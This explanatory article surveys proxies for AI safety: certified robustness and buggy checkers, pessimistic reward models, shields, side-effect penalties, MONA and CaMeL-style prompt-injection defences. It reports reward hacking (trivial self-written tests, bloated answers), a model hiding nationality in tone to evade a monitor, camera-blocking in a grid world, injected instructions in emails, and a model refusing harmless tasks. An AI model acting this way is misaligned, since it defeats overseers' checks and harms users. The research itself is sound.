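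Training with tighter bounds has often produced worse networks, even though tighter bounds reject fewer robust images. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit network with several kinds of bound, each time measuring certified accuracy at an ε of 0.3. Intervals, the loosest kind, gave 86.8%, while the tighter kinds gave between 69.8% and 83.7%.

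One of these, hBox, proves everything that intervals prove on any fixed network. Jovanović and colleagues show that with a perfect training method it would therefore do at least as well as intervals, yet it reached only 83.7%. The shortfall must come from how training uses the bounds rather than from the bounds themselves.

Their explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to lower. Training changes the weights in small steps, guided by the local slope of the loss. Some tighter bounds switch between two formulas as the weights change, which can make the loss jump in a way the slope doesn't predict. Balauca and colleagues give an example with one neuron, ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. As w rises past zero, a popular tight method's lower bound suddenly falls from 1 to 0, although the real minimum stays at 1. Tighter bounds can also be very sensitive to small changes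 in the weights, which leaves training stuck at poor solutions.

Balauca and colleagues tested this explanation by averaging the loss over many slightly altered copies of the weights, which smooths out the jumps. In one comparison, the tight method's certified accuracy rose from 90.04% to 91.88%, above the 91.23% that intervals achieved with ordinary training. Since the bounds were the same before and after, this is good evidence that rough losses were at least part of the problem.

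Another part of the answer is that training adapts networks to their checker. Melis and colleagues cite a finding that training with intervals produces networks on which intervals are unusually accurate, whereas other training doesn't. A proxy that is far too cautious about existing networks may therefore be quite accurate about networks trained to meet it. Jovanović and colleagues cite a theorem that networks with interval proofs can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so suitable networks exist, although current training doesn't find them.

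### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Every certified training method has settings, such as α, that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Each method can therefore produce a curve of results, but researchers have usually published only one point on it. If one network has 55% standard accuracy and 35% certified accuracy, and another has 50% and 36%, we can't tell which method is better, because with different settings either method might have beaten the other on both measures.

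Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared the curves. They used an automatic search to try 300 combinations of settings for each of four main methods on each test, and kept those that no other combination beat on both measures. The new curves were nearly always better than the published results. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, an older method called CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of standard accuracy over its best published result.

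In the earlier benchmark figures that Melis and colleagues reproduce for 8/255, plain interval training has a standard accuracy of 48.51% and a newer method 54.28%, with almost the same certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that with careful tuning, all four methods performed about equally well at 8/255, and that plain interval training was among the best choices when standard accuracy matters most. Much of the apparent progress had come from poor tuning of the older methods. At 2/255, however, the newer methods performed better than their inventors had reported.

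Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose settings using the test images, which inflates the reported results. When they chose the settings on separate images, every curve got worse. Their main comparison followed the common practice to match earlier work, so their own best figures are somewhat inflated too.

Giving the verifier more time, by contrast, removes little of the remaining over-caution in networks trained to be provably robust. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 left the final curves unchanged, and for one method it reduced total checking time from 1,311 hours to 208.

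### When the checker is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the checking program is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that one published program was incorrect. That program implements a method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving an image by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If the margin is greater than L × ε, no allowed change can alter the answer.

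Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the true constants stayed about the same, but a bug made the program calculate far smaller ones. At an ε of 1.58, the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

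The network can therefore have been robust at no more than 1,318 of the 10,000 images, or about 13%. The supposed lower bound is far above this upper bound, which is impossible if the checker is sound. Running attacks on certified images is therefore a useful way to test a checker.

Because of a second bug, the program certified an image as robust at every ε whenever all its scores were equal, even though an exact tie is the least stable result possible. An attacker who knew the network could search for images that produced such ties. Rounding caused a third bug, in which the program could calculate a constant of zero when weights were tiny, implying that no change to the image matters.

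The method also had a design weakness. It estimated how much each layer can stretch a change in its input, using a procedure that approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping this procedure early gives too low an estimate, which makes the guaranteed distance of protection too large. Other procedures approach the value from above, so stopping them early leads to over-caution rather than false guarantees.

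Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. Their program calculates with exact fractions, but the network it certifies still runs on ordinary computer arithmetic. Rounding in that arithmetic can cause leaks even if the checker has no bugs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that rounding can invalidate a proof of robustness. Mathematically, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1, but a computer that works from left to right can lose the 1 in rounding and get 0. If it subtracts 2⁵³ before adding the 1, it gets 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only on certain hardware or software. Every verifier they tested could be fooled, because each one proves facts about the network as computed with exact arithmetic, not as it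 actually runs. The networks were deliberately malicious, so the result doesn't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

Even in these experiments, the formula covers only part of what people want from a classifier. A proof shows that an answer is stable, but Brau and colleagues stress that a stable answer can still be wrong. Researchers can count correct answers on test images because those images are labelled. A new image in use has no label, so a proof about it can't establish that the answer is right.

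The formula is also harder to apply to text. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies a text classifier against a limited number of edits, but a single edit, such as adding the word "not", can change the right answer. They also know of no transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that has been proven robust over distances comparable to those for the image networks here.

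A requirement such as "gives no real help towards a biological weapon" has no formula, so no proof can supply the lower end of the bracket. Attacks can still produce suspicious answers, but an expert has to judge whether each one would really help, and experts may disagree. With neither end of the bracket, researchers can't separate a checker's over-caution from a model's real failures as they can with photographs. They also can't estimate the size of the loss from these experiments, because it ranged from 0.2 points on digits to 23 points on photographs even with the requirement written down exactly.

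## Experiments with pessimistic rewards and restricted training

Nobody can write a formula for whether a chatbot gives the answers people really want, so developers usually train a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Some researchers guard against errors in these scores by making them pessimistic. Others restrict the agent by removing risky actions, penalising large effects on its surroundings, or training it to look only one step ahead.

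### Why optimisation finds a reward model's errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N sampling*. A language model writes N answers to a question, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of the answers are excellent, and one in 1,000 is bad but scores even higher because of an error in the reward model.

| N | Chance of at least one excellent answer | Chance that the bad answer wins |
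|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

After the first fifty answers, further sampling mostly raises the chance that the reward model will give one of them far too high a score. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers don't want.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound with the same shape. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most roughly

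C/N + √(N × ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. C is larger if the language model rarely produces the good answers, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers. With C at 10 and ε at 0.01, the sum is 0.2 for 100 answers but about 1 for either 10 or 10,000. The bound isn't just pessimistic bookkeeping, because they also construct cases in which the loss really does grow with N.

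### Conservative Q-learning

Researchers met this problem earlier in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try new actions. The agent estimates each action's Q-value, the total reward it expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. If the records contain no example of an action, its Q-value is a guess, and an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value tends to pick one whose value it has guessed too high.

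*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a training method that lowers the Q-values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. The intended property is that the policy performs as well as the agent estimates, and the proxy is a high value after this adjustment. If the adjustment is strong enough, the method provably gives a lower bound on the policy's average value. In the tighter of its two versions, though, the estimate for a single action can still be too high.

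*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for how far the estimate falls below the true value when there are no approximation errors. The shortfall depends on how much the new policy π differs from the policy in the records, π₀:

Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a), summed over the actions a.

For a policy that always takes one action, this simplifies to 1/p − 1, where p is that action's share of the records. The shortfall is 0.11 if p is 90%, 1 if p is 50%, and 9 if p is 10%. The method is therefore most cautious about good actions that the recorded agent rarely took.

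The same paper reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated walking tasks as the share of random actions in the records rose. This fits the formula, but a larger random share also leaves fewer expert examples, so over-caution may explain only part of the decline.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

Another way to get a pessimistic score is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. Suppose three models each give two answers a score out of 10. The last column subtracts half the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

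| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 | 6.2 |

The mean selects A, and both pessimistic rules select B. If models 1 and 2 overrated A because of its confident tone and it deserves a 3, the pessimistic rules have prevented a mistake. If A deserves a 9 and model 3 underrated it, they have rejected the better answer. The minimum is a true lower bound on the score an answer deserves whenever at least one model does not overrate that answer. Underrating every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The loss comes from underrating the best answers more than the others.

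In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules on language models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the "true" quality of each answer. They trained five much smaller models on its preferences, differing only in their random starting points and the order of the data. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preferences, because human judges disagree with one another about that often. The intended property was a high score from the large model, and the proxy was a high pessimistic score from the five small ones.

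With best-of-N sampling, the experiment showed no leaks under either pessimistic rule, and true quality never started to fall as N grew, even with 12,500 answers per question. Final scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when some preferences were reversed. The plain mean also beat a single model, but with reversed preferences its true quality eventually declined. Caution therefore didn't reduce quality overall here compared with using one model, although the experiment didn't compare the chosen answers with the best ones available.

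True quality did decline when the researchers used the scores to train the language model itself, which allows it to move much further from its ordinary answers. Both pessimistic rules reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for straying from the starting model stopped the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance significantly.

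### When all the models share an error

Suppose the three models also score a third answer, C, at 8, 8 and 7. C is a long bulleted list that deserves a 4, but people in the training data slightly preferred lists, and all three models exaggerated this preference. C's minimum is 7 and its variance is small, so the mean and both pessimistic rules now select it. The minimum, which was supposed to be a lower bound, is three points above C's true value.

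Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found errors of this kind in models trained on real human preferences. For each task, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained networks five times each, producing 25 reward models. Models that shared a pretrained network tended to make the same mistakes, so groups drawn from different networks worked better. On a summarising task, best-of-N answers beat the starting model's answers 90% of the time with a group drawn from different networks, 87.3% with a group that shared one network, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

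However, the researchers also found five kinds of reward hacking that survived even in the more varied groups:

- A model trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- A model trained to write good summaries made them twice as long.
- The same summarising model also copied much more of the original text.
- A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries.
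- That model also left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

The minimum did worse overall than the mean and the other rules they tried. It therefore caused some over-caution without stopping these leaks. The conclusion is less favourable than Coste and colleagues', probably in part because the data differed. Randomly reversed preferences create errors that differ between models, whereas people's real preferences can make every model err in the same direction.

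Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging a group of models with a shared bias leads to the policy that is best according to their biased average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that disagreement between judges reveals errors peculiar to one judge but not errors they all share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which several language models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the judges' combined score kept rising, because the model had found patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

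### How much caution is too much

Developers commonly add a second safeguard by penalising a language model for straying from its starting point during training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, measured the downside of this penalty when the reward is already pessimistic. They fine-tuned a reward model against a selector that repeatedly chose the highest-scoring of 64 summaries. Each round lowered the scores of the chosen summaries relative to ordinary ones, while still requiring the reward model to predict the human preferences in the data. The resulting scores are roughly the lowest that those preferences allow.

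They then trained a small language model on each reward and had a larger model compare the small model's summaries with human-written ones. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the small model's summary.

| Reward used in training | With the penalty for straying | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The intended property is that people would prefer the summaries. With the ordinary reward, removing the penalty causes a severe leak. With the pessimistic reward, the same penalty lowers the result by 4.8 percentage points because it excludes good policies far from the starting model. The best result in each row is almost the same, so the experiment is stronger evidence that combining two kinds of caution can be excessive than that the new kind is better. The larger model that judged the summaries could also have blind spots.

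A designer can add pessimism later, when choosing among finished answers. Huang and colleagues' method picks an answer at random with probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where p₀(y) is the language model's own probability of writing answer y, r(y) is its score, and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like a quantilizer, the method limits how much more likely any answer can become. A larger β makes it more cautious.

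Suppose four equally likely answers score 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, the method picks the top two with probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%. With β at 0.5, it picks the top three with probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%. If all the scores are correct, this more cautious setting averages 0.87, while always picking the top answer would score 1.0. In return, the method has a minimum level of performance that more sampling can't lower, as Huang and colleagues prove.

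This method treats all unusual answers as similarly suspect, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call it overly conservative in practice. Their criticism carries some weight because Block worked on both papers. They instead train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. When the prediction for an answer is poor, that answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from its score.

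They tested the method on questions with known answers, so the intended property was correctness. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answer, first at the best N and then at N = 512. They trained the prediction network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
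| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Pessimism improved every result, even at the N where the reward model performed best, but accuracy still fell at large N under every rule. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that its scores there did more harm than good.

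The penalty depends on how unfamiliar an answer is, though, and correct answers can be unfamiliar too. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty demoted a wordy wrong answer from first place among 1,000 to 996th, partly because the answer ignored the required format. It might also have demoted a correct answer that ignored the format. A more accurate prediction network tended to give slightly worse results, because it predicted even unusual answers well and so failed to flag them.

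### Shields that remove risky actions

A *shield* restricts an agent's actions instead of changing its rewards. The designer starts with a model of the environment that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next, then marks some situations as forbidden, such as falling into lava. For each action, a program called a model checker calculates the chance of ever reaching a forbidden situation if the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards. The shield removes every action whose chance exceeds a limit, and the agent learns using the rest. If safety depends on past events, as in "never open the valve before the alarm is off", a small automaton can record what has happened so far.

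Suppose a robot can reach its goal by taking three steps along a ledge, each with a 2% chance of slipping into lava. A shield that checks each step against a 5% limit allows all three, because the robot could always turn back after the next one. But the chance of slipping somewhere on the ledge is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, which exceeds the limit if the designer meant 5% for the whole trip. To prevent this, the shield has to track how much of the permitted risk the robot has already used.

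Uncertainty about the model can cause over-caution. If each step really has a 1% chance of slipping, crossing the whole ledge has a risk of only 3%. A shield that accounts for the possibility that the chance is as high as 2% per step would still forbid the full crossing and force the robot to take a longer, less rewarding route. Using the single most likely estimate avoids some of this loss, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shields built this way often earn good rewards but give no guarantee, so they can permit unsafe behaviour.

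In small simulated worlds, researchers can count both safety violations and lost reward. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent had to keep its chance of reaching a forbidden situation low enough, and the shielded agent did so throughout training and testing. It also earned all or almost all of the available reward in four grid worlds, though in two of them it took much longer to learn than an ordinary agent. In those two, the agent had to get past lava to reach its goal. The ordinary agent immediately learned to go straight ahead, while the shielded agent had to find the safe path. In a video-streaming task where safety and reward conflict, the shielded agent's reward improved but stayed below zero.

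That shield relied on a known model of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in which the agent had to learn the model as it went along, with 100 runs of each of 21 configurations. In most environments, violations were about as frequent as with a shield that used the true model. Reward dropped when the shield first changed, after 1,000 episodes, because the updated shield blocked some actions the agent had learned to use. The drop was mostly temporary because the agent adapted, but the paper acknowledges that a shield can permanently reduce reward where risky behaviour earns more of it.

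A low number of violations can also mean that an agent has learned very little. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a shield that uses a trained network to estimate the safety of whole sequences of actions. On a large map, the shield reduced violations by 87% and 83% compared with the only two other methods that reliably solved the task. Several other methods also had few violations, but they never learned to reach the goal. The shield still let some violations through, as expected when the network that checks safety is still learning.

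Shielding sometimes improves reward. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal without an opponent catching it. The unshielded agent never learned to escape, so its reward stayed low. The shield blocked moves that would get the agent caught, so the shielded agent could focus its learning on the task. On a slippery cliff, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava throughout training, while the shielded agent fell in only a few times.

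### Penalties for large effects

Shields need a list of forbidden situations. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, a method meant to avoid harmful side effects that nobody has listed. Its proxy is that an action should barely change the agent's ability to pursue various other goals. An action that greatly changes this ability for many goals probably also affects something people care about.

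One common form of the adjusted reward for action a in situation s is

R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

R is the task reward, and Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue the i-th of n other goals after acting. The formula compares this with how well the agent could pursue the same goal after doing nothing, and λ sets how much the difference counts.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel. The direct route earns a reward of 1 but breaks a vase, which changes the robot's ability to pursue the other goals by 0.5 on average. The detour earns 0.8 and changes that ability by 0.1.

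| λ | Direct route | Detour | Do nothing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | takes the detour |
| 10 | −4.00 | −0.20 | 0 | does nothing |

Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, and almost any useful action changes something, so a high enough λ always makes inaction the best choice. The formula also penalises improvements. A robot that repairs a jammed door, and can then reach more places, loses as much reward as one that blocks an equally useful door. The formula can also miss harm, since a robot could frighten a child without changing its own ability to do anything. Doing nothing can also be an unsafe baseline, as it is for a car on a motorway.

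*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis with a chapter on the method, nevertheless reports encouraging results. In simple simulated environments, agents earned reward for their main task while avoiding side effects, although nobody had told them what counted as one. This worked even when the researchers chose the other goals at random. But these environments had few possible side effects, and the designers already knew which ones to look for. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that changes during use, and gives a formal guarantee about how often violations occur. Adjusting λ could also reduce needless inaction, because a designer no longer has to guess a high value in advance.

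### Training one step at a time

Some harmful strategies consist of several steps that each look harmless. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to prevent these by restricting how far ahead training looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe the method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for its immediate reward and for all the reward that follows. MONA reinforces it only for

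immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens later. An agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance. This is meant to prevent the agent from learning harmful multi-step strategies. The proxy is stricter than that goal because it also removes the incentive to learn beneficial strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Unlike Hubinger's version of myopia, it restricts training and doesn't require the finished model to be indifferent to consequences.

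The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on higher-quality tests it had not seen.

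In another setting, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more negatively for applicants of some nationalities, and used this tone as a code when making its decisions. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing. To confirm that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality, and the model's score fell sharply.

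With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality. Ordinary training scored higher only by breaking the rule, so MONA's lower score was not due to over-caution.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode after one box, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then earn the reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from data released by DeepMind. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases, with no camera-blocking.

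These results show little loss of real performance, but the approval in the grid came from a policy that could already do the task properly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, an agent trained one step at a time could fail at the task. Optimizing over more future steps restored performance, but optimizing over too many brought back the camera-blocking.

Farquhar and colleagues worry most about losing good strategies that no human would have approved, and the experiments couldn't measure that loss either. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose risks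 they considered limited.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Hacking over several steps can also return if approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model complete the loan decision and based approval on the result, the model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries.

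The safest kind of approval would reward an action only if the overseer could finish the task from there without the agent. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't carry out. They prefer an overseer who judges how useful an action looks, assuming the agent will continue the work.

A real overseer's judgement would be less reliable than the approval in the grid experiment. Heath replaced that approval with the predictions of two simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and hacked behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. The classifiers may have been too cautious or too inaccurate for the agent to learn from. The agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it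 may have needed more training. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so this run is weak evidence that the restriction worked.

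## Experiments on AI agents confined to checkable actions

AI agents now read emails, files and web pages for their users, and strangers write many of them. A stranger can hide an instruction in one, such as "forward the user's private messages to this address", and the agent may obey it. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. The intended property is that text the agent merely reads can't steer its actions.

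Nobody can check this reliably by inspecting the text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that there is no known way to make a language model reliably follow instructions in one part of its input and treat the rest as mere data. A detector that catches 99% of attacks isn't good enough either, because attackers will search for the other 1%. Some designers therefore ignore what a text says and look only at where it came from. Their stricter proxy has two parts:

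- *Fixed plan*: untrusted data may not add any action to the agent's plan.
- *Data policies*: untrusted data may go into an action only where a written policy allows it.

Ordinary software can check both. The designers know that this approach stops agents from solving arbitrary tasks, as stated in a paper quoted by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

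### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, enforces both parts. Willison explains how it handles a simple request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model sees the request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
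2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record its source and who may read it.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It has no access to tools, so a hidden instruction can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter copies the email's tags to the address, because the address came from the email.
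5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user has already approved Bob's address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

Willison had proposed the two-model design in 2023, without the tags. It already prevents an email from adding a step to the plan. But a hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the policy check is meant to catch this.

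The check is over-cautious whenever Bob really has a new address. Asking the user for approval avoids the block, but Debenedetti and colleagues warn that users who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

### What each part costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software that can be run with or without prompt injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with no data policies, so its results show how much the fixed plan alone reduces performance. The study divided the tools among several cooperating agents, which made little difference to how many tasks undefended models completed.

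| Model | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | With CaMeL | Successful attacks, undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many of the harmless tasks. Of the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, it completed 91.1% without a defense and 84.4% with CaMeL.

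The fixed plan lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 40 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 13. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the plan brought it no benefit on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 doesn't need a defence, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. CaMeL adds a guarantee that also covers attacks that aren't in any benchmark.

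Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested how the data policies affect task completion by running CaMeL with and without them on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Turning the policies on reduced completion from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. With only 16 tasks, each figure is uncertain by more than 20 points either way, but the drop was large for both models. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without the policies, and none succeeded with them.

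*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, on the full AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, another defence, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59 of those tasks but did not stop every attack.

### Why the tasks fail

Some tasks are impossible under the rules. If a user asks an agent to read a bill and pay it, the user wants the agent to take the recipient from an outside text. Three of the 16 banking tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file in this way. The tags are the same whether the file is genuine or an attacker has replaced it, so a policy has to allow the action in both cases or block it in both.

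Garby and colleagues allow such tasks through explicit exceptions. In their agent, Randori, the planning model can mark particular data as trusted, but only before it sees any outside text. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs with these exceptions and 62.5% without them. Using MiMo-v2.5, it completed 64.6% with them and 54.2% without. In 1,296 attacked runs with exceptions, two attacks succeeded, both by replacing the contents of a file that told the agent whom to pay.

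CaMeL's policies probably also block tasks that a more precise set would allow. Even without exceptions, Randori completed 54.2% of the runs with MiMo-v2.5, compared with CaMeL's 37.5%. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and has a different design.

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies on all 97 tasks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Of the 48 failures, 22 were planning errors, where the plan didn't do what the user had asked. In most of the other 26, the policies blocked the plan. An undefended agent would probably have made some of the planning errors too, so the rules probably didn't cause all 22.

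Planning is harder under CaMeL. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output format. They found that most failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if its plan already includes it as a branch. Stronger models may fail fewer tasks this way because they anticipate more branches.

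A plan with too many branches does little to restrict an agent. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the task said to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. The file's contents could then determine which action ran without adding one to the plan, and an attack succeeded this way. CaMeL's data policies were off during the test.

### How tags spread

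The interpreter gives anything it computes from a tagged value the same tag. Some systems go further and tag everything an agent does after it reads a tagged text. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls, and the third opens a web page that only two later calls use. If the system tags the agent's whole memory, the last eight calls carry the tag, and a policy may block any of them. If it tracks each value separately, only the call that opens the page and the two that use it carry the tag.

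In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spreading, known as *label creep*, without language models. In their main tests, five agents with persistent memory shared 20 tool calls per task, and some calls introduced a "sensitive" tag. The researchers measured the share of calls that carried the tag. A policy might block these calls, but the measure doesn't show how many it would actually block.

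With four sensitive calls, sending every message through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication, because agents that pass on a tagged message pick up the tag. Using more agents reduced the spread of tags because each agent has a separate memory. But if all of them can communicate directly, there are 10 links to monitor among five agents and 190 among twenty. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Even the best arrangement left many calls tagged, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove tags. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also warns that cautious tagging can make agents unusable without rules for removing tags safely.

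A more precise tracker can avoid much of this. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES, another system that tags data by source, with a new tracker called NeuroTaint, which analyzes meaning. In 140 test cases where untrusted data had not spread to the action, FIDES flagged 94 and NeuroTaint flagged 1. However, NeuroTaint doesn't offer the guarantee that strict tagging is meant to provide. In 40 cases where untrusted data had an indirect influence, NeuroTaint missed 3 and FIDES missed 23.

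Secrets can also get past CaMeL's tags. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter tags a variable when it changes the variable because of a secret condition, but not when it skips the change because of that condition. The unchanged variable then reveals the secret but carries no tag. They built Randori in a new language whose interpreter comes with a computer-checked proof that tags follow such influences. The proof does not cover what an attacker could learn from whether a program finishes.

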